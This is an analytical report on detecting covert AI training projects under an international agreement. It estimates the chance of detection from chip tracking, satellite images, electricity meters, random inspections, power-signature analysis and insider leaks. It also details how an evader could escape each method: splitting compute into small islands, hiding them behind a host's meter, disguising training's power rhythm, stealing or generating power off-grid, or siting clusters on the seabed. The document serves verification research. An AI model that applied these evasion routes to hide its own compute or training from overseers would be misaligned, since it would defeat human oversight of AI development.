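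Under this approach, the verifier locates every chip once and then makes sure that none disappears. Inspectors could do this by counting the chips and using security cameras. New chips could instead prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so an evader who extracted the key could fake the location. An evader could also keep the chip offline. The verifier would then know that the chip had stopped answering, but not where it was.

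Chip tracking is weakest for hardware that already exists. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of these chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect it to cover a very high share of them fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. Finding the last few per cent would be much harder, and governments might pressure companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a census could ever prove that no secret government data centre exists.

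A verifier may also miss chips that a country makes itself. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, so a verifier without access to Chinese factories would have to estimate a large part of the supply. Foreign suppliers don't always know where their products end up either. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC. The US government found out only after the sales.

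Better records may still not lead a verifier to a specific building. Epoch AI now tracks imports by country, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A verifier can use such data to decide which country to search, but finding the building still depends on satellites, power records and informants.

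### Why a shortfall is not a found project

Under the working standard, detection means knowing where the chips are, so knowing that chips are missing is not enough. A typical error at this stage is to read that investigators have documented over 40% of the estimated smuggling and enter 40% as the chance of detection during chip acquisition. If the chance of noticing the purchases is 40%, and the chance that this leads investigators to the site in time is 20%, the stage probability is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

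A shortfall also does not prove that a covert project exists. One broker in Epoch AI's cases arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Smuggled chips may be spread among hundreds of ordinary businesses that want computing power but aren't planning a banned training run. In Megaspeed's case, Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

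### Estimates for the three reference projects

The table uses AI Futures Project's range for the chance of noticing a diversion of a given size. For the single site, the upper figure is the 25% that Epoch AI assumes, because an evader without a government's help might have to buy from smugglers. The last row assumes that one in five noticed diversions leads to the site before the deadline. That share is a guess, because no published data measure it.

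| | Islands | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in H100e | 2,100 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of end-2025 stock | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of noticing the diversion | under 10% | 10–25% | over 90% |
| Chance of finding the site this way | under 2% | 2–5% | about 18–20% |

The true chance of detection is probably close to zero for the islands. One dealer told the *New York Times* about a single order of 2,000 chips, which would almost supply the whole project. The evader could instead buy 16 chips at a time. Even if investigators traced one of these purchases, they would find only one of the 130 islands.

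The single site needs about as many chips as one large Chinese reseller sold between April and July 2025. The reseller's reported sales for that period were $400 million, which would be enough to buy roughly 18,000 H100e. The market can therefore supply such a project, though purchases on this scale attract attention. If the evader bought the chips legally before the agreement, the chance of detection depends on the census. A purchase in the evader's own name would appear in the manufacturer's records, and inspectors could ask to see the chips. If the evader used a shell company that has since closed, inspectors might have no one to ask about the chips.

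For the state project, the figures depend heavily on the date and the country. Half a million H100e is 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, but would be 1% of a stock of 50 million and 0.25% of a stock of 200 million, which the verifier could easily miss. Half a million H100e is 45% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers, not counting smuggled chips, so China would struggle to remove that much from its declared stock unnoticed. The United States could take the same amount from Google alone and leave the company with 90% of its chips.

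## Estimating the chance of detection from the building and its power supply

Finding the building or its power line gives inspectors a place to visit, which a count of missing chips does not. The evader has to house, cool and power the chips, and a verifier can look for signs of all three. The chance of detection depends mainly on how large each site is and whether the verifier can read electricity meters in the host country.

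### What satellites see during construction

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images with pixels about ten metres across, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less can show individual fans on a cooling unit.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; a row of backup diesel generators along one side; and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. In China, the substation is often inside its own building.

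These features appear late in construction. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists eight steps that analysts can follow from space: site clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning. Until the cooling and substations are installed, a data centre can look like many other large buildings.

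The same study followed a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing to suggest a data centre. By 14 October, the day before the announcement, a free Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

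Even if workers install the cooling only in the last few months of construction, a verifier could recognise the single 20,000-chip site around month 14 of the invented schedule, two years before the detection deadline.

Ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, not the chips, indoor cooling equipment or anything underground. Clouds can also hide a site for long periods. Analysts can sometimes infer the planned rack layout from the foundations, but only if a satellite photographs the site before the roof goes on.

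### Public maps of data centres

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public map of AI data centres. The first version, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered by then. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the map covered 86 sites and 44% of delivered computing power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is therefore out of date.

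The map's coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests more effort would locate more sites. But 46% is not the chance of finding a covert project, because the owners of these sites weren't hiding them. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports and databases, then uses satellite images to confirm and measure what it finds. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centres they discovered while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park.

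We can also infer little from a site's absence from the map. If the world now has about 50 million H100e, the map gives no location for roughly 27 million of them, more than 50 times the size of the state project. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

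The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large halls can look too generic. That judgement is about analysts using commercial images, not intelligence agencies.

Images are much more useful once the verifier has a location. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, and about 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate for a site that used 32 megawatts would usually fall between 23 and 45 megawatts. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

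Images can also expose a false declaration, at least when the photographers already know where the site is, as they did with Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. In April 2025, their aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, though the company had been offered permits for 15.

### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three methods of finding a site from its physical traces, for sites of four different sizes. Each method needs a different kind of access.

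| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | none | works | works | fails | fails |
| Satellites, site concealed | none | partly works | fails | fails | fails |
| Aircraft and drones | airspace | works | works | partly works | fails |
| Aircraft and drones, site concealed | airspace | partly works | fails | fails | fails |
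| Power records | electricity company | works | partly works | partly works | fails |
| Power records, site concealed | electricity company | partly works | fails | fails | fails |

The ratings for satellites and aircraft follow from how buildings get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100e produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

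A large cooling plant on a small building is therefore suspicious, but it isn't enough on its own to identify a data centre. Three per cent of the smaller American commercial buildings is more than 170,000 buildings. Few of them would have 10 megawatts of cooling, but a search would need images good enough to pick those out.

The breaking point of 10,000 H100e is based on one open-source program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that an intelligence agency might detect smaller ones. They also say that the effect of concealment is highly uncertain, so the "concealed" rows are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

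By these ratings, satellite imagery would reveal the single site if its owner made no effort to hide it, but probably not otherwise. The state project is five times the largest size in the table, so a verifier has some chance of finding it even if the government conceals it. The government could divide the chips among 50 sites of 10,000 each, which would make each site harder to find but give the verifier 50 chances to find one.

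The breaking point will also correspond to more computing power over time, because the visible cooling plant depends on megawatts and each megawatt will support more computing power. Parshall's figures for a B200 server imply about 1 kilowatt per H100e instead of 1.6, which would cut the single site's power draw from 32 megawatts to about 20. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of computing power per watt improving 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for the same computing power would fall from 32 megawatts to 10 in about two and a half years.

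### Sites on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed that draws 150 to 200 megawatts. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

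Construction would be much more conspicuous. The evader would need large pressure vessels, which perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards in the world can make, and a power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay. Satellites can watch the shipyards, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, so ships would have to keep returning to the site. According to the study, detection would therefore be much more likely during construction and maintenance than from the running machines. If the evader laid the cable before the agreement began, only the maintenance visits would be left to notice.

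According to the study, a covert project is less likely to use the seabed than a mine or an ordinary industrial building on land. Deliveries and staff look normal at an industrial building, and there is little construction to see. A verifier that finds no new building may still detect the chips' electricity use.

### The electricity use of a small island

Parshall asks whether the American power grid could reveal a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. In practice, servers use about 80% of their rated power, so 16 chips draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts at the meter.

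The average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so an island in a house would use as much electricity as about 20 homes. It would also need extra air conditioning all year. Parshall therefore rules out houses and looks at commercial and industrial customers.

Parshall calls an island with its own meter a bare island. An electricity company can use hourly readings to check two ways in which it differs from most businesses. First, its average load is higher. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Second, its load factor, the average load divided by the peak, is close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. About 85% of American commercial meters already record use every hour or every 15 minutes.

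Parshall found six flat loads among 796 buildings. At that rate, a screen of all 943,000 buildings would flag about 7,100 by mistake. Inspectors could visit every flagged building, and they would find the whole network if the 130 islands were bare. The estimate is rough because the sample is mostly university and public buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts, about twice an island's load. Flat loads could be more common among buildings with loads as small as an island's.

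An evader could lower the load factor by running the chips half the time, but would then need twice as many chips and sites to finish on schedule.

### Finding electricity that nobody pays for

An evader might avoid the meter altogether by stealing power. Electricity companies look for theft with an energy balance, which compares the power that enters part of the grid with the power that customers' meters record:

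unbilled power = power supplied − power billed − losses in the wires

The comparison often covers one feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to local customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders. The comparison can detect only power use that no meter records. If an island pays its bill, its use appears on both sides and cancels out.

The best-documented case comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers stole electricity for their lamps. BC Hydro, the province's public electricity company, estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours in 2006 and 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, or about 1.6% of its sales. Police files suggest that the lamps at each site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip island. On that basis, Parshall estimates 3,000 to 4,800 sites. If ventilation and cooling made up much of the load, the number would be perhaps 1,200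 to 1,700.

BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010, and Parshall takes this to be about a tenth of the sites. The company then installed smart meters, and by December 2015 it could compare customers' readings with readings from 9,116 points on the grid. It credits the programme with reducing theft by more than 80%.

The energy balance contributed only part of that reduction. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro didn't begin adding readings from grid devices to its theft analysis until October 2014. Some growers may also have stopped stealing before anyone found them, so the 80% isn't a detection rate. The remaining 20% would still have averaged about 19 megawatts, enough to power nearly 750 islands.

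However, an evader with 130 islands needs all of them to stay hidden. If each had only a 10% chance of discovery in a year, the rate before smart meters, and the discoveries were independent, the chance that all 130 stayed hidden for the year would be 0.9¹³⁰, or about one in a million. A careful evader with a large network would therefore pay for its power rather than steal it.

Instruments that take a reading every second could also detect the jump in demand when an island switches on. On a campus network in California, a 26-kilowatt jump was five to seven times as large as the noise left after an energy balance. False alarms make this method hard to use across a whole country. At one false alarm per feeder per day, American electricity companies would have to handle about six million a month.

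### How often electricity companies find hidden loads

Other electricity companies have found loads much smaller than an island's. According to court filings, Sacramento's public utility sent police the addresses of homes that drew more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about a seventh of an island's load. Malaysia's national electricity company reported 14,489 premises where cryptocurrency miners had stolen power between 2020 and 2025.

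These numbers don't show how many sites the companies missed. Iranian officials, however, said that the authorities had seized 240,000 cryptocurrency mining machines over three years and that about 700,000 were still running. If so, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines.

China's experience also suggests that hidden computing can survive a determined search. In 2021, the government ordered grid companies to look for miners in their records of unusual electricity use. University of Cambridge researchers estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at almost zero that August and 22% in September, which they interpreted as a sign of significant underground mining.

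Miners are an imperfect comparison. Each works alone, so one discovery doesn't threaten the others, whereas a verifier may need to find only one island to start an investigation. On the other hand, most of the cases Parshall collected involved theft or businesses on household tariffs, which gave the electricity company a financial reason to look. It has no such reason to investigate an island that pays the commercial rate, so a regulator would have to request the search.

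### Islands behind another customer's meter

Islands are hardest to find from electricity data when they are inside a larger business and share its meter. Parshall assumes that an island goes unnoticed if it uses less than a fifth as much power as its host. Under that assumption, a 16-chip island needs a host that uses at least 128 kilowatts on average, and about 235,000 American sites use that much.

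The verifier can't tell from the meter which of these sites holds an island, but it can inspect some of them at random. Suppose there are k islands, each in a different host, and inspectors visit a share f of all possible hosts. If every visit to the right host succeeds, each island escapes with probability 1 − f. The chance that all of them escape is approximately

(1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 5%, so

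f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For 130 islands, f is 2.28%, or roughly 5,400 of the 235,000 hosts. Spread over two years, that is about 2,700 inspections a year. When the number of islands, k, is large, f is close to 3/k, so doubling the number of islands roughly halves the number of inspections.

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's totals for three sizes of run are as follows:

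| Size of run | Islands of 16 chips | Share of hosts to visit | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if island size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 21% | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2.3% | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 0.23% | 267 | 804 |

The last column is higher because inspectors who don't know the size of the islands must also search for larger ones in larger hosts.

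Small runs are the hardest to detect. Two islands could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within 740 days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 78% of the hosts, or about 91,000 a year, which is three times as many inspections as OSHA carries out.

The table also assumes that every visit to the right host succeeds. An inspector might miss disguised racks, or the evader might move them before the visit. Nobody has measured how often such visits fail, but if half did, the number of inspections needed for 130 islands would double to about 5,300 a year.

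Another assumption is that electricity data reliably reveal any island that uses more than a fifth as much power as its host. Parshall tested a simple rule that flags a meter if its monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. The rule missed 17% to 26% of islands in hosts below the size limit. Adding these hosts back to the random search would nearly double the number of inspections again. With both corrections, finding 130 islands would take about 10,000 inspections a year, still only a third of OSHA's total.

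False alarms could add more work than either correction. With no islands present, the rule flagged 17 of 804 meters. About a million American accounts use at least as much power as an island but fall below the size limit for hosts, so the same rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms for each year of data. Parshall's totals don't include visits to check these alarms. Officials could resolve some using records, for example if a business had reported a new production line, but the combined workload might still approach OSHA's.

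Inspections with a 95% chance of finding at least one island would still miss most of the network. Visiting 2.3% of the hosts would reveal about three of the 130 islands on average, and the other 127 could continue training. To find half of the islands by random inspection, inspectors would have to visit half of the hosts, about 117,500 sites. The first discovery is therefore valuable mainly as a lead, because the islands have to exchange updates and network records from a captured one might help investigators find the rest.

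Random inspection has an important advantage over satellites and meter data, because better camouflage on the outside of a host doesn't make inspectors less likely to choose it. To lower the chance of selection, the evader has to keep its islands out of the group of sites that inspectors choose from.

The single site could be hidden in far fewer places. Its host would need to use about 150 megawatts on average for the project to stay below a fifth of the host's use. Parshall counts roughly fifty such industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit all of them. About half of their power comes from their own generators. A site that diverted 32 megawatts of its own power would have to sell less electricity or make fewer goods, and either change would show up in official statistics.

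### Who controls the meters

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about power. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret data centre. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They also think a government could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run. The United States, for example, has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

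The two conclusions seem to conflict because they assume investigators have different access. Parshall's islands use less than a two-hundredth as much power as that 6-megawatt site, but Parshall considers a private evader in a country whose authorities can read every meter, trust the readings and send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that deceives a foreign verifier. A 6-megawatt load is easy to overlook from abroad, but an official with the customer's monthly readings can ask what the power is for.

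Parshall leaves out three matters, including off-grid power, which no electricity company would measure. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and expect it to attract less attention as more data centres build their own power plants. But a power plant is large, so the evader may gain little if satellites can see it.

Another is the law. American courts give businesses less protection from searches than homes, and regulators can obtain administrative warrants, but Parshall doesn't examine whether regulators could screen every commercial meter. Sacramento's electric utility faces a lawsuit over the lists it gave to police.

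The counts of buildings and hosts also apply only to the United States. Some other countries have suitable instruments. For example, State Grid, China's main grid company, compares the electricity supplied to the area around each local transformer with the amount billed there, and flags areas that lose more than 7%. Parshall calculates that stealing power for one island would push an area's losses above 7% if the area drew less than about 650 kilowatts on average. But the Chinese government owns State Grid, so a foreign verifier could rely on its data only if an agreement allowed independent checks.

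### Estimates from buildings and power

The following estimates give the chance of finding chips before the detection deadline. The satellite figures are judgements based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings, and they apply when the evader tries to hide the site.

| | Islands | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | close to 0% | 10–40% | 30–70% |
| Meter data and inspections | 67–89% for at least one island | over 90% | no independent data |

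For the islands, the second row assumes 2,700 random inspections a year. Only 18 months of the two-year run fall before the deadline, so the chance of detection by then is 89% if inspectors find an island every time they visit its host, and 67% if they miss it half the time. To reach 95% by the deadline, a verifier would need about 3,600 inspections a year, even if inspectors never missed an island they visited. These figures count finding a single island as detection, though that locates only 16 of about 2,100 chips.

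The figure for the single site applies to an evader that uses the public grid in a country where the authorities cooperate. Without access to meters and sites, the figures in the second row fall to nearly zero for both the islands and the single site.

The state project would use about 800 megawatts, as much as 650,000 American homes. Its government would control the meters, so the verifier would have to look for power plants and transmission lines in satellite images. The satellite estimate already includes that evidence, so counting it again as separate evidence from the power supply would overstate the chance of detection.

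## Estimating the chance of detection from operation, staff and use of the model

Once its chips are running, a covert project gives off heat, needs repairs and, if it is split into islands, sends data between them. These signs are easier to interpret at a site the verifier already suspects than to find by searching a whole country. People who know about the project are more useful for a search, because a single informant can give the verifier an address.

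### Heat, repairs and network traffic

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, so an infrared image can show that a cooling plant is working, which an ordinary photograph can't. Infrared mainly helps analysts tell a working site from an empty one, because the heat comes from equipment they already look for in satellite photographs.

Repairs bring people to the site. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have about 7,000 failures. The total hardly depends on the number of chips, because a larger cluster has more failures a day but finishes sooner. The single site would have about ten failures a day for two years, while the state project would have about 240 a day for a month.

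Technicians have to fix many of these failures by hand. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* lists cleaning dust off optical fibres and reconnecting transceivers, the devices that link chips to the network, as common repairs. A state could instead install spare chips and connections and leave the broken ones in place, but according to the paper, this would probably delay a training run on the seabed severely.

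The 130 islands would have about 730 failures in two years, or five or six each. If every failure needed a visit, a technician would go to each island about once every four months. Visits would probably be less frequent, because operators can solve some problems remotely and a two-server island has few of the network links that fail in a large cluster.

Orders for spare parts could also attract attention. In Microsoft's two-year trial of an underwater data centre, fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. That implies a rate of up to 8% on land, or about 200 of the single site's 2,500 servers. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft's servers contained no H100s or similar chips. But an evader who expects to need 200 spare servers can buy them with the rest, leaving no later order for a supplier to notice.

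The islands send model updates over outside connections. At the one gigabit a second that Parshall assumes, each connection could carry about 11 terabytes a day in each direction, which would be a lot for a small office but not for a business that stores backups or distributes video. MIRI acknowledges that an evader can also disguise the traffic, so network records are mainly useful once inspectors have found an island.

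### The rhythm of training at a power meter

When a large cluster is training a model, its power draw drops by about 30% about once a second, each time the chips exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested how reliably a meter on a site's power supply can detect this cycle when the operator claims to be doing only inference (running finished models for users).

The study used simulated power readings because operators keep measurements from large sites private. In each simulated data centre, one main job had 90% of the peak power, and several small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

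A simple detector would look for a peak at one frequency. This works if the training keeps a steady pace, but real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. The study's detector therefore follows the peak as it moves. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that gives the highest value of

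V = (ΣL − λ ΣJ) / n

Here n is the number of frames, and L measures how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame. J is the number of steps the path moves up or down between one frame and the next, and λ is the penalty for each step, which the study sets at 1. Training produces a strong signal that drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Inference produces scattered noise, so a path that follows the strongest frequencies makes large jumps between frames and is penalized for them.

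The study set the alarm threshold so that 1% of recordings without a main training run would trigger it. At that threshold, the detector caught every training run when the pace drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs when it drifted by 1.5 cycles a second, the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 cycles a second.

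These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second, because that smooths out the whole cycle. Ordinary smart meters record far too rarely to show the pattern. Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When it removed at least 90% of the variation near the training frequency, the detector caught only about half of the runs.

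The study also tested eight ways of disguising training, across 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, which varies the amount of work in each step, made the detector miss 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with false alarms at about 0.1% of honest sites.

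This disguise also makes training less efficient. A small test model, with only 30 million weights, needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. With that penalty, the single site would need almost four years to match an undisguised two-year run, far beyond the 740-day limit. But nobody has measured the penalty for large models.

Monitoring for more days would leave the chance of detection at about 87%, the figure for the first day. Nearly all the runs that escaped on the first day ran at a pace that suited the disguise, and by the study's calculations this test would never flag them. An analyst who treated each day as a new 87% chance would wrongly put the chance of detection above 99% after three days.

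### Why the meter seldom finds an unknown site

The verifier has to install the meter on the right power line and protect it from tampering. By then, it already has an address.

Fast instruments further up the grid could in principle be used to search for unknown sites. Parshall reports using high-frequency readings to distinguish training from inference upstream of the customer's meter. But a 30% drop in the power of an island's servers is only about 5 kilowatts, and the instruments that protect American feeders are typically accurate to within 6 to 18 kilowatts. They may register rapid changes more precisely, but Parshall found no public data to test this. The drop may also be smaller than 30% on an island, because it comes from many chips pausing together. The study of data-centre power found a variation of only about 0.4% on a single chip. A national search would also need fast meters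 on every feeder.

A matching power cycle doesn't prove that a site is training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that large batches of inference, other repetitive computing and a chip's own power controls can produce a similar cycle. The meter may also detect fine-tuning that the operator is allowed to do, and it can't show how large a run is. The study didn't model an operator who smooths the load with batteries, though a second meter between the batteries and the chips could still detect the cycle.

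Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a verifier would struggle to classify a state's computing from power use, especially without access to the code. Newer results are more encouraging but haven't been confirmed at a real data centre. The best evidence from real hardware comes from measurements taken much closer to the chips, where a probe on the power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

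For the three reference projects, the power pattern adds almost nothing to the chance of finding the chips. It is more useful as proof once a building is under suspicion. If a state lets inspectors in but won't let them examine the computers, a day of power readings could give other governments evidence they can check for themselves.

### People who know about the project

Staff and suppliers can expose a project at any stage. A dealer may know who bought the chips, an electrician may wonder why a small office needs 26 kilowatts around the clock, and a researcher may know what the model is for. Estimating the chance of a tip-off once for the whole project is safer than estimating it for each stage, because the same people can appear in several stages. An analyst could otherwise count the same informants twice, for example in the estimates for chip purchases and for staff.

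The number of people who know about the project depends on its design. MIRI argues that the hosts would know, as would the technicians who would have to visit every island, and that an evader could never guarantee their silence. However, MIRI has a network of tens of thousands of islands in mind, and its argument is weaker for a network of 130. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

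Automation could reduce the number further. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project might then need few researchers, though it would still need people to install and repair the chips.

### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that someone gives a secret away. The aim was to show that supposed hoaxes, such as faked Moon landings, would involve too many people to stay hidden. The formula is

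L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that a given person among them reveals it in a year. φ is the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a year. The model assumes that people leak independently and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. It covers deliberate and accidental leaks by insiders, but not discovery by outsiders.

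Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it happened:

| Case | People | Years | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

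Grimes used the lowest of these values, about four leaks per million people per year, to avoid overstating the chance of a leak. For a project that 1,000 people know about for five years, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1000, or 0.0041, and L is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0041), or about 2%. With the leak rate from the FBI case, the same calculation gives 66%.

The head counts are one reason for this large gap. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls them guesswork. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire workforce, but perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 people knew, the estimate of p would be 100 times as high. Grimes chose high head counts to get a lower bound on p.

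Robbins also objects that the sample leaves out unexposed secrets, which could make leaks seem more common than they are. Grimes accepts this possibility but expects the cautious head counts to outweigh it. Three cases are too few to settle the question. All three come from American institutions, so they are a poor guide to a project in an authoritarian state.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out on the journal's website that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate on groups that shrink as their members die. Some of the resulting curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time:

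L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The correction doesn't affect results for groups of constant size, including the 2% above.

The formula has another problem that matters when leaks are likely. It uses φ as a rate, but φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even if everyone involved were certain to talk, the formula would give only a 63% chance of exposure after a year. Replacing φ with pN avoids this:

L = 1 − e^(−pNt)

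For 1,000 people over five years, this still gives 2% at the low rate, but 71% instead of 66% at the FBI rate.

Even when an insider speaks up, the people they tell may not act. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI's tests, sent hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them. In the Tuskegee case, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the scandal didn't break until 1972. Delays that long would outlast all three reference projects, so insiders need a way to contact the verifier directly.

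The table below applies the last formula to the three projects, up to the detection deadline for each. The head counts are invented.

| | Islands | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know | 300 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Months until the deadline | 24 | 38 | 25 |
| Chance of a leak at the low rate | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a leak at the FBI rate | 14% | 32% | 78% |

The two rates are too far apart to give a useful estimate. The higher rate is least plausible for the state project, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish leaks severely. Both rows are also calculated as if everyone knew about the project from the first month, although many people would join later.

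### Recruiting, rewarding and interviewing insiders

Grimes's model covers people who talk without outside encouragement. An intelligence service can raise the chance of detection by concentrating on the insiders most likely to cooperate. Suppose it identifies 20 of the 1,000 people and has a 2% chance each year of persuading each one. Over five years, the chance that at least one cooperates is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, compared with 2% from unprompted leaks. This assumes the attempts are independent, but one clumsy approach could alert the project's security staff and spoil the rest.

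AI researchers may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, partly because of the dangers AI may pose. Mulligan gives no figures on how many would cooperate. Scher and colleagues expect some people involved in secret training runs to report the runs out of concern about superhuman AI.

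However, Mulligan expects AI to make spying harder too. Security services can use it to search camera footage and travel records for signs that an intelligence officer has met a source, which used to require large surveillance teams. False reports will also be easier to produce, because someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a covert project and sell a steady supply of details about it. The verifier therefore has to confirm a tip, for example with satellite images or an inspection.

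Several proposals for AI agreements would make it easier for insiders to come forward. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Only two, both from MIRI, would monitor where AI researchers work.

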